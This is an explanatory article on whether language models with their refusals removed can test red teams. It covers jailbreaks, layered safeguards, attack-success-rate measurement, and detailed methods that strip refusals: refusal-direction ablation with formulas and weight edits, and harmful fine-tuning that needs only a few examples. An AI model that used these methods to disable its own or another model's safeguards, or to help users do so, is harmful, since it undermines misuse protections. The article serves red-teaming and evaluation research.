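# Removed refusals and naturally arising jailbreak weaknesses in language models as targets for testing red teams

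## Refusals, jailbreaks and the testing of red teams

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models trained further to answer people. The developer of a chat model publishes a policy on what people may use it for and trains it to turn down requests that break the policy. Turning down such a request is called a *refusal*. Refusals fail on some inputs, so developers hire outsiders or set up their own teams to find those inputs before anyone with bad intentions does. Such a group is called a *red team*. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes a red team's job as simulating an adversary's attacks so that defenders can find strategies that work. The US military used the term in the 1960s when it modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, according to *Red-Teaming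 for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024).

Good red teams are hard to tell from bad ones. One proposal is to give a team a model with a weakness the organiser already knows about and see whether the team finds it. The easiest such model to make is one with its refusals removed, but it is unclear whether this tests the right thing.

### How a model learns to refuse

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the developer trains the network to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. The resulting model can continue almost any document, including a chemistry textbook or a malware tutorial, but it does not yet reliably answer questions. Given one question, it may write four more, as if continuing an exam paper. *Instruction tuning* then trains it on requests paired with good answers until it answers by default. At this point it tends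 to answer harmful requests as well as harmless ones.

*Safety training* teaches a model when not to follow instructions. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) names two methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training reinforces the kind they prefer. In constitutional AI, a written set of principles replaces much of that human judgment. Developers often blend safety training with instruction tuning, so treating them as consecutive stages is a simplification.

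Safety training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so a model that refuses a question usually still contains the answer. Clymer and colleagues distinguish "gating" a capability, which keeps users from reaching it, from "shaping" it, which keeps the model from having it at all. Refusal training only gates capabilities. A developer could instead remove dangerous documents from the training data or erase particular knowledge afterwards, but Clymer and colleagues call the effectiveness of removing documents an open question and current methods for erasing knowledge fragile.

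Jailbreaks exploit that gap. A *direct request* is a forbidden request made without disguise or persuasion. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer a forbidden request it refuses when asked directly. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, while others use an *attack template*, a reusable wrapper that fits many forbidden requests. The most general kind is what Clymer and colleagues call a universal jailbreak, a mechanical procedure that turns any question into an input that gets the answer unrestricted access would give. The usual explanations are that the model's tendency to follow instructions outweighs its training to refuse, or that its safety training didn't cover that kind of input.

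### Refusal and the layers around it

Commercial chat models are protected by safeguards outside the model itself. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer with safeguards that they expect frontier companies to use. A separate model, the input classifier, screens every request, and rejects and logs the harmful ones. The remaining requests go to the assistant, which may refuse them. An output classifier then examines the request and the reply together and can block the reply. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a warning and a ban, and in egregious cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return. The developer also pays for reported jailbreaks and retrains the assistant and the classifiers on them every 24 hours.

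Developers also distinguish a model's refusals from the safeguards around it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI may enforce some of its policies by monitoring use and acting against accounts, which a tester would not see in a single exchange as they would a refusal. It sorts red teams' access by which safeguards are in place, from a model with none, to one with refusals but no outer layers, to the finished product. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a stress test in which a red team finds new jailbreaks that evade the safety fine-tuning, which tests the refusals in particular. It also recommends giving the red team extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more effort.

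A jailbreak of the model does not always breach the product, because an output classifier may catch a reply that the model should have refused to give. A team that does get harmful text out of the product has beaten several safeguards together, and the developer needs good logs to work out which of them mattered. Removing a model's refusals does not affect a classifier that sits outside the model.

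### What the buyer of a red team gets

OpenAI asks each red teamer to report findings in a set format. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a report usually includes the prompt and the model's output (or the whole conversation), the category of harm, a risk level, and notes on how the tester chose that level. The developer then works out which findings violate an existing policy and fixes what it can. It may also turn the testers' prompts into automated tests to rerun on later models. In one case, red teamers found that "visual synonyms" bypassed the defences against sexually explicit pictures in OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. The system card, the public document that accompanies a new model, usually includes a summary of such work.

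A red team's report records what the team found. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of red teaming an "existence proof", because the team shows that a bad behaviour can occur. The buyer would also like to know what the team missed, which the report cannot show. Suppose a model has *N* weaknesses of some agreed size and a team finds each with probability *q*. The expected length of the team's list is then *Nq*, so the list gives the buyer a rough estimate of the product, but the buyer needs to know *N* and *q* separately. For example, a list of three fits a model with three weaknesses and a team that finds them all, but it also fits a model with thirty weaknesses and a team that finds one in ten.

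A red team's report that lists no weaknesses deserves particular suspicion. *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable* (UKTN, 2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold increase. A team that stops after an hour or two could therefore miss a jailbreak that it would have found with a few more hours of work.

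Red teams also search unevenly. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises and found that crowdsourced testers under time pressure tended to stay with risk areas where harmful output was easy to produce, so harder areas may have gone completely untested. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes a similar point by comparing AI red-teaming to a bank that hires burglars to test its security. Lockpicks help a burglar attack the doors but hinder one trying to charm the staff, and a mismatch between tools and priorities can give the bank a false sense of security.

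Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reported in February 2026 that many buyers cannot tell whether a vendor can test a real system or only run a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. The article describes a buyer's guide from OWASP, a software-security organisation, which counts stock jailbreak libraries passed off as original work and vague claims of complete coverage as signs of a weak vendor. This advice is sensible, but it concerns methods and reporting, and a red team could satisfy it and still miss most of a system's weaknesses.

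Clymer and colleagues' argument that a model is safe enough to deploy rests partly on the claim that red team members are, on average, more competent than the novice criminals they stand in for. Their hypothetical developer supports this claim by hiring on technical skill and credentials, paying bonuses for success, and dropping contractors who do much worse than the rest. The last measure compares red teamers only with one another, so a team whose members are all equally poor would pass it.

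### Attack success rate and the judge

Red-team results increasingly include an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that a judge counts as yielding forbidden output. The *judge* decides whether an output is a refusal, compliance or real harmful help. It can be a panel of experts, another language model with a set of criteria, or a program that only searches for telltale phrases.

A rate looks like the yardstick that the bare list lacked. Chouldechova and colleagues show how much it depends on choices that reports often leave out. One of these is what counts as an attempt. Many studies score a forbidden request as a success if any of several tries gets an answer. If a single try works with probability *p*, then at least one of *K* independent tries works with probability

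1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, the number of samples per request in one study they reanalysed, this comes to about 98%, so the same model and request give a rate of 1% or 98% depending on the counting rule.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tried repeated sampling on Llama 2 7B Chat, Meta's 2023 model. They took 160 supposedly forbidden requests from an earlier study and sampled fifty replies to each with the model's randomness turned up, using no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. The earlier study had reported 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreak methods on that model, though with a somewhat different judge. The model is old, but sampling more replies raises the chance of at least one success on any model whose replies vary. The researchers also found that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly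 broke OpenAI's policy, so a model that answers the other nine has not clearly failed.

Judges make mistakes too, and not evenly. Write *α* for the true probability that an attack succeeds, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that a tester should expect to report is

TPR · *α* + FPR · (1 − *α*).

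Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true attack success rate, *α* = 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the expected measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. The rate is 0.60 if the judge recognises 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, and 0.46 if those figures are 76% and 16%. A reader who saw only the two measured rates would conclude that one system was safer.

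Even an accurate attack success rate covers only the attacks that people tried. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that in a spring 2025 contest, nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on AI agents, which are models that can take actions as well as write text. A little over 62,000 attacks, or about 3.4%, succeeded, but every system broke its own rules at least once. A system with a low rate can still have a serious weakness that few people tried to exploit, and a red team's score does not drop if it misses that weakness by never looking in the right place.

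### Testing the testers

Laboratories have long had this problem. When a laboratory reports no lead in a sample of drinking water, the water may be clean or the instrument may be faulty, and the report doesn't show which. An outside organiser can check by sending out samples whose lead content it has already established and comparing the laboratory's results with the known values.

This is *proficiency testing*, which ISO/IEC 17025 defines as "evaluation of participant performance against pre-established criteria by means of interlaboratory comparisons" (quoted in *Proficiency testing*, a glossary entry from ERA, the European Union's rail agency). A companion standard, ISO/IEC 17043, *Conformity assessment* (2023), sets requirements for the organisers of such tests, including how they determine the correct value for each test item and check that the items are uniform and stable. It covers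 more than chemistry, because the term "laboratory" includes every kind of body that assesses whether something conforms to requirements.

ISO/IEC also distinguish proficiency testing from exercises that evaluate a *method*, because those exercises need participants whose competence is already established. Similarly, if an unproven red team attacks an unfamiliar model and finds little, the result is weak evidence about both the team and the model.

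A *proficiency test* for red teams scores a team against an answer the organiser already knows. This is looser than the laboratory definition, since a single team can take the test without being compared with others. The organiser deliberately puts a flaw, called a *planted weakness*, into a system and checks whether the team reports it. If the organiser plants *m* flaws and the team finds *k*, then *k*/*m* estimates *q*, the factor that the buyer could not see. Software security has a precedent in the 2025 AIxCC contest, whose organisers injected flaws into existing open-source code, including that of the data-transfer tool curl. *AIxCC curl details* (2025), by curl's maintainer, examines the flaws injected into curl.

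The estimate carries over to real work only if the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the real ones and call for the same skills. The real flaws here are *natural weaknesses*, input regions where a model fails to refuse although nobody intended it to fail. The simplest flaw to plant is much broader, because it removes refusals generally. An organiser can do this by *ablation*, which deletes the component of a model's activations or weights that lies along a direction influencing refusal, or by *harmful fine-tuning*, which trains the model further to comply with forbidden requests. The result is a *weakened target*. Developers already use similar models for another purpose. Clymer and colleagues, for example, have a developer compare the safeguarded assistant with a "helpful-only" version that answers everything.

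A weakened target has a known answer, which a proficiency test requires. But a model that has lost all its refusals answers direct requests, so by definition nobody can jailbreak it, and jailbreaks are a large part of what developers hire red teams to find. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a red-teaming competition in which attacks developed against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way around. This is some evidence that success against weak models does not transfer to more robust ones, but it concerns attacks, and the skill of the people who devise them may transfer differently. It is unclear whether success against a model stripped of its refusals shows that a team can find weaknesses in one that still refuses.

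## Removing refusal by ablating a direction

A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and represents each token as a long list of numbers, its *activations*. Each layer of the network reads these numbers and adds to them, and the final version determines the next token. A list of numbers can be treated as a point in space, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. Activations lie further along a concept's direction when the text involves that concept. The refusal direction is one of these, and many chat models mostly stop refusing if they cannot represent it.

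### The direction and the projection

To find the direction, a researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and records the activations at the same point in the network each time. Write *μ* for the average over the harmful requests and *ν* for the average over the harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between them, scaled to length one:

*r* = (*μ* − *ν*) / |*μ* − *ν*|.

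For any activations *h*, the dot product *r* · *h* (multiply matching entries and add up the results) measures how far *h* extends along *r*. Ablation subtracts exactly that much:

*h*′ = *h* − *r*(*r* · *h*).

Since *r* has length one, *r* · *h*′ is zero whatever *h* was.

Suppose activations had only two entries, with *μ* = (5, 5) and *ν* = (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *r* = (0.6, 0.8). Take a harmful request with activations *h* = (6, 4). Then *r* · *h* = 3.6 + 3.2 = 6.8, and ablation gives

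*h*′ = (6, 4) − 6.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.92, −1.44).

The same operation sends both averages, *μ* and *ν*, to (0.8, −0.6). The averages differ only along *r*, so removing it makes them equal whatever the numbers are. Individual requests still differ in every other direction, as (1.92, −1.44) and (0.8, −0.6) do. Ablation also changes harmless requests, reducing their average component along *r* from 2 to 0. The edit therefore does more than make harmful requests look like typical harmless ones.

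An editor can also build the change into the model permanently. Parts of the network add to the activations by multiplying some input by a matrix of weights *W*. Replacing each such matrix with

*W*′ = (*I* − *rr*ᵀ)*W*,

where *I* is the identity matrix, strips the component along *r* from whatever that part adds. In the example, *I* − *rr*ᵀ has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), so a part that would have added (6, 4) now adds (1.92, −1.44), as before. If nothing in the network ever adds a component along *r*, there is nothing for the projection to delete, and the two versions of the edit are equivalent.

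### The original tests

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced this edit in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They tested it on 13 open chat models from June 2024 or earlier, which came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then ran two tests on new requests.

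The first test used 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which the unmodified models refused. Removing the direction lowered refusal rates, and a separate classifier judged many of the answers unsafe. The second test added the direction to the models' activations on 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

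Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The tests support this, but they do not show that it is the only such direction. Ablating a different one might also stop the model from refusing.

The researchers also measured how often the edited models gave harmful answers to 159 direct requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The table gives these attack success rates in per cent, along with those of the unedited models under their default *system prompts*, the text that a developer places before the conversation to guide the model.

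| Model | Unedited | Ablated, default system prompt | Ablated, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The edit did little damage to the models' other abilities. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, compared with 79.9 before the edit. Across most benchmarks the average drop was under 1%, although Qwen 7B fell from 48.1 to 41.8 on grade-school mathematics. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Every edited model did worse on it, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, topics close to those that models refuse, so a model without refusals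 might well answer them differently.

Arditi and colleagues estimate that the edit costs under $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. Unlike harmful fine-tuning, it requires no examples of harmful answers.

They call the work an existence proof, say that their method for extracting the direction is probably not the best, and warn that the results may not carry over to larger or proprietary models. They also say they don't know what the direction means. It could represent harm or danger, with refusal as a consequence.

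### One direction or several

Later work has mostly disputed the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) finds a direction by training instead of taking a difference of averages. A random vector is adjusted so that ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests but changes its answers to harmless ones as little as possible, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. On Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, ablating the trained direction worked about as well as ablating the difference of averages and had fewer side effects. For example, Gemma 2 2B scored 55.8 on TruthfulQA before any edit, 47.8 after ablation of the difference of averages and 51.4 after ablation of the trained direction.

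They then searched for whole regions of such directions. A *cone*, in their sense, is the set of all sums

*λ*₁*b*₁ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ

in which the *b*'s are perpendicular directions and no *λ* is negative. Two perpendicular arrows, for instance, give the quarter-plane between them. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time, and this generally disabled refusal, although the weakest directions got worse as the cones gained dimensions.

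Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism, because ablating one early in the network may weaken another in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect, so they set a stricter condition. Two directions are *representationally independent* if ablating either one leaves the other just as strongly expressed in the activations at every layer. They trained for this property and found several directions that barely affected one another and still disabled refusal far more often than random directions did. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together worked better than ablating the difference of averages.

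This is good evidence that more than one direction controls refusal. It is not evidence against ablation, because the researchers selected each of these directions for its power to disable refusal when ablated. The number of separate mechanisms is less certain. Training pushed all the directions towards the same target answers, which came from models with the difference-of-averages direction ablated, and Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that these shared targets may keep the method from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

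Models also refuse requests for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, questions with missing information, and questions that treat the model as a person. It compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity was 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and crime, but 0.13 between a general safety direction and the direction for incomplete questions.

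With a few exceptions, adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more than nine in ten requests, including harmless ones. The reasons given in the refusals varied by direction. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced refusals from Gemma saying it was only an AI, while most of the safety directions produced refusals that cited law and morality. Joad and colleagues explain this pattern with a tool that breaks activations down into many small features. About 5% of the features ranked among the most refusal-related in all 11 categories, and a longer tail of features did so in only some.

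Removing the directions gave a very different result. In Gemma, ablating any one of the category directions undid at most 14.1% of refusals, while the best single direction the team built from other selections of prompts undid 81.1%. The best directions for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B undid 69.5% and 87.1%. In their summary, Joad and colleagues attribute these figures to a direction that draws evenly on all 11 categories, but in their detailed results they list them under other selections of prompts. The direction that draws evenly on all categories undid an average of 46% of refusals on Gemma, 38% on Llama and 35% on Qwen.

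So a direction can be sufficient for refusal without being necessary for it. This could not be seen in the original tests because they used directions chosen for being both. Joad and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that every comparison of harmful and harmless requests will produce the same refusal direction. They are only limited evidence against ablation, since ablating a well-chosen single direction still removed most refusals in all three models.

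In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) accept that refusal involves several features. But ablating only the difference of averages in four models sharply raised the attack success rate on 200 harmful requests, so the other features did not work as a backup. They compare this to a safety system that fails open, and propose retraining models to refuse while all the known refusal directions are ablated, which forces refusal to re-form along new ones.

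If refusal depends on one direction partly because of how developers train models to refuse, then different training should make ablation less effective. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that this can happen when the refusals in the training data open in more varied ways. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), which uses a popular name for the edit, measured how much refusal remained after direction-based removal in recent open models and their predecessors. The share was higher in the newer model by 36.9 percentage points for OLMo, 10.7 for Qwen and 4.7 for Gemma, and lower by 1.2 for Mistral Small. But newer models may refuse more to begin with. After subtracting that difference, the changes were +36.0 points for OLMo, −2.4 for Qwen, +3.7 for Gemma and −19.2 for Mistral Small, so only OLMo had become much harder to ablate. A different removal method left slightly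 less refusal in the newer OLMo than in the older one, which suggests that its refusals had become harder to remove along a direction but not harder to remove in general.

### Which refusals survive

Ablation applies globally. The edited model loses the same component at every token, whether the user asks for a poem or instructions for building a bomb, so direct requests succeed against it. A jailbreak, by contrast, leaves the weights unchanged and works only on inputs that contain it.

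However, an edit that acts on every input does not necessarily remove every refusal. Joad and colleagues ablated a safety direction in Gemma and tested the edited model on 47 requests per category, all of which the unedited model had refused. The edited model refused none of the requests about crime, hate speech or inappropriate topics, and 6% of those for professional advice. It still refused 11% and 15% of requests in two broader sets of harmful requests. It also refused between 34% and 45% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities or addressed to it as if it were human, depending on the category.

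Most of the surviving refusals in Gemma therefore have little to do with safety. For example, a text-only model can't paint a portrait, so its refusal to do so doesn't enforce a policy and wouldn't matter to a red team. For forbidden requests, "global" fairly describes the edited Gemma. It fits Llama 3 8B less well, since after ablation that model still refused 43% of the requests in one of the two broader harmful sets. The researchers had picked those requests based on Gemma's behaviour, so it is unclear how many Llama would have refused before the edit.

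*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also found ablation least effective on Llama. Ablating a direction at one layer reduced refusal on harmful requests from 57.5% to zero in an OLMo model and from 100% to zero in a Qwen model, but only from 90% to 47.5% in a Llama model. This edit was weaker than the original method, which ablates the direction across the whole network, so the Llama result doesn't show that full ablation would have failed. A simple classifier could read moral content from the models' activations with perfect accuracy both before and after the edit, so an ablated model may still represent a request as wrong even when it no longer refuses it.

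*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested ablation on four models that write out a chain of thought before they answer, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Ablation increased harmful compliance in all four, but it separated refusal from general abilities less cleanly than in ordinary chat models. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) traces refusal in reasoning models to both the activations and the written reasoning. Shifting the activations had less effect when the model had to continue from its original chain of thought than when it could write a new one. A permanently ablated model writes its reasoning with the edit already in place, so that reasoning probably does less to preserve refusal.

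A model can also stop refusing and still give no harmful help. When Arditi and colleagues asked an ablated Llama-3 70B for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it answered that the Earth is round. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) ablated only some components of the refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B, and in one setting formal refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 75%. But 15% of the outputs were deflections, such as remarking that the request was dangerous, and only 10% (two of 20) were neither refusals nor deflections. A judge that only looks for stock refusal phrases could count a deflection as a success and make the edit look more thorough than it is.

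The system prompt causes the largest exception to "global" in these experiments. With its default prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, the ablated Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 4.4% of direct requests, against 62.9% without the prompt. The wording alone does not explain this, because the ablated Qwen 7B still gave harmful answers to 75.5% of requests when Arditi and colleagues gave it Llama-2's prompt. Across 12 different system prompts, the ablated Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to an average of 30.0% of requests, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while the ablated Qwen 7B averaged 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. If an organiser ablated Llama-2 70B but left the default prompt in place, the red team would be testing a model that still withheld harmful answers to about 19 direct requests in 20.

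## Removing refusal by further training

Ablation requires a copy of the model's weights. Harmful fine-tuning, the other common way to make a weakened target, can work without one if the model's developer sells fine-tuning as a service. It uses the same training procedures that developers use to teach refusal.

### Training on answers and training on scores

*Supervised fine-tuning* starts from requests paired with the answers that the trainer wants. A language model assigns some probability to every possible answer, and training adjusts the weights to make the wanted ones more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as minimising the sum, over all examples, of

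−log *p*(*a* | *s*, *u*),

where *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's request and *a* the wanted answer. The expression is zero for an answer that the model is certain to give and grows as the answer becomes less likely. It is about 4.6 at a probability of 1% and 0.7 at 50%, so training has most to gain from answers that the model would hardly ever have given. Nothing in the formula concerns safety. A developer who pairs forbidden requests with refusals teaches the model to refuse, and anyone who pairs them with compliant answers teaches the opposite.

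*Reinforcement learning* needs the requests but no answers. The model writes several answers to each request, and a judge scores each one, here with higher scores for fuller compliance. Training then makes the answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. In the version that most of this research uses, the weight given to an answer with score *r* is

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *d*,

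where *m* is the average score in the group and *d* the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes three refusals, which score 0, and one compliant answer, which scores 1. Then *m* is 0.25 and *d* is 0.5, so each refusal gets −0.5 and the compliant answer gets +1.5. If all four answers are refusals with the same score, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that request. The method therefore depends on the model complying now and then, at least in part.

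Reinforcement learning selects among answers the model already produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains the model on text from elsewhere. In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) think this is why reinforcement learning changes a model less. They measured how far each kind of training moved the model's output probabilities from the original, using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed. On ordinary tasks, the divergence was 0.02 after harmful reinforcement learning and 0.13 after harmful supervised fine-tuning.

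### How little training it takes

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training on ten harmful examples could undo most of a model's refusals. They tested the retrained models on 330 forbidden requests from 11 categories and measured the share of answers that GPT-4 gave the highest harmfulness score. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8%, and the training cost less than $0.20. For Meta's Llama-2 7B Chat, ten examples and only five weight updates raised it from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty examples raised it to 80.3%.

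Qi and colleagues infer that safety training had changed these models only superficially. This fits the view that refusal training blocks a model's capabilities without removing them, since ten examples could hardly teach a model chemistry it did not already know.

Harmless training data can also weaken refusal. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of answers with the top harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the more vulnerable categories, on both models and with every harmless dataset. This damage is closer to a natural weakness than the damage from deliberate harmful fine-tuning, because nobody intended it and it affected some kinds of request more than others.

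Both of those models are now old, but later work has found the same weakness in newer ones, often with less data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, compared six fine-tuning methods on four open models. With the most data-efficient method, 13 examples, one for each category of harm, were enough to make three of the models much less safe. Only one of the six methods, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, worked on the fourth, Google's Gemma 2. Refusals are therefore generally easy to train away, but how easy depends on the model and the method.

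Reinforcement learning needs even less preparation. Liu and colleagues used 64 requests without answers and reached an average attack success rate of 96% across five models. With ten requests, they reached 89% on Llama 3 8B. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduced the training set to a single request and tested the method on 15 models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The request concerned disinformation and did not mention violence, illegal activity or explicit content (Microsoft, 2026).

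Russinovich and colleagues report that training on one request beats ablation, with average scores of 79% and 69% across the 15 models. The score multiplies the attack success rate by the share of ordinary ability that the model keeps. The results for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B are more mixed. The ablated version had the higher attack success rate on three of the five collections of forbidden requests, by two to five percentage points, while the trained version was well ahead on the other two (93% against 70%, and 46% against 18%). The researchers used publicly released ablated models instead of making their own, so the comparison depends partly on how well other people had done the ablation.

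Existing defences restrict the training itself. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) describes a method that estimates the risk of each batch of training data and holds the model closer to its original behaviour when the risk is high. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate from 0.3% to 97%, while this method kept it below 4%. A company that sells fine-tuning could impose such a defence on its customers, but an organiser who has the weights and wants a weakened target would leave it out.

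### The same two models weakened in three ways

In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) tested whether ablation, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning produce the same kind of model, in which case an organiser could use whichever was cheapest. They applied all three methods to Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For both kinds of training they used 64 harmful requests from the same collection, and for ablation they used the projection described earlier.

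The weakened models first answered direct requests from two collections, AdvBench and HEx-PHI. GPT-4o mini scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Both models scored close to 5 with all three methods, so this test alone shows little difference between the methods.

Their scores on ordinary tasks are very different. The table gives percentage scores for school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and following detailed instructions (IFEval).

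| Model | Version | Mathematics | Programming | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 83.8 | 85.4 | 68.9 |
| | Ablated | 84.7 | 84.8 | 69.5 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 83.7 | 84.1 | 66.8 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 74.6 | 71.3 | 24.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 76.9 | 68.3 | 60.3 |
| | Ablated | 77.0 | 66.5 | 60.9 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 77.5 | 68.9 | 60.9 |
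| | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.4 | 0.0 | 23.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning destroyed almost all of Llama's ability to do mathematics and write programs, while ablation and reinforcement learning barely affected either. But reinforcement learning lowered Llama's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 64.1 to 49.1, compared with 62.1 after ablation.

The results in this table may not apply to supervised fine-tuning in general. Kabir and Tiganj used a learning rate (roughly, the size of each adjustment to the weights) a hundred times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning. They also had to choose when to stop the supervised training. When they stopped early, the model complied noticeably less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, but further training did more damage to its abilities. They acknowledge that these differences may explain part of the damage.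 They tested only two small models and did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary from run to run.

Other studies suggest that some loss is common but a collapse is not. Liu and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 8B harmful supervised fine-tuning, and its average accuracy on three tests fell from 81.0% to 67.4%. One of the three was the same mathematics test, and the model almost certainly scored higher than 2.4% on it, because with a score that low it would have needed almost 100% on both of the others to reach that average. Zhang and colleagues' most effective method left Llama 3.1's average on four general tests at 77.1, slightly above the original 76.4.

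*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) separately compares supervised fine-tuning with ablation on six models. The fine-tuning data was mostly harmless, with a small share of harmful examples. Fine-tuning reduced general ability by 13.4% on average, against 2.2% for ablation, and did more damage than ablation in five of the six models. For an organiser who wants a weakened target that otherwise behaves like the original, ablation and reinforcement learning look like safer choices than supervised fine-tuning, though a careful trainer might avoid most of the damage from fine-tuning.

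Kabir and Tiganj ran a further test that also qualifies the near-perfect compliance. It pooled prompts from HarmBench and BabyBLUE, a benchmark designed to separate real harmful help from answers that only look harmful. The table shows the share of all prompts each model complied with and the share that produced harmful output that passed validation.

| Model | Version | Complied (%) | Validated harmful output (%) |
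|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 23.6 | 19.8 |
| | Ablated | 68.7 | 53.8 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 74.4 | 56.2 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 67.3 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 23.3 | 21.8 |
| | Ablated | 77.6 | 60.0 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 80.7 | 66.4 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 46.0 | 30.9 |

The ablated models complied with 69% (Qwen) and 78% (Llama) of the prompts, but only 54% and 60% of all prompts led to validated harmful output. These shares are not directly comparable with the earlier scores, which are averages on a five-point scale and come from different prompts. But they show that a model can score near the maximum on two well-known prompt collections and still produce no validated harmful output for at least 40% of the prompts in another set. The original models already complied with almost a quarter of the prompts, so some of the ablated models'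 weakness existed before ablation.

Halloran also found that models can keep refusing many requests after fine-tuning or ablation. On a set of 323 forbidden requests, the six models still refused between 22% and 51% after supervised fine-tuning, and between 10% and 71% after ablation. The model that refused 71% was a reasoning version of Qwen3 4B, which had refused 81% before ablation. Ablation lowered the refusal rate more than fine-tuning did in three models and less in the other three. An organiser therefore can't assume that a target will answer every direct request just because a standard method was used to weaken it.

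### Recognising harm and refusing it

A model that stops refusing may no longer recognise harmful requests, or it may recognise them and answer anyway. *No Two Devils Alike* (2024), a study of fine-tuning attacks on Llama-2 7B Chat, divides refusal into three stages: recognising the harmful request, beginning a refusal and completing it. Further training could disrupt any of these stages.

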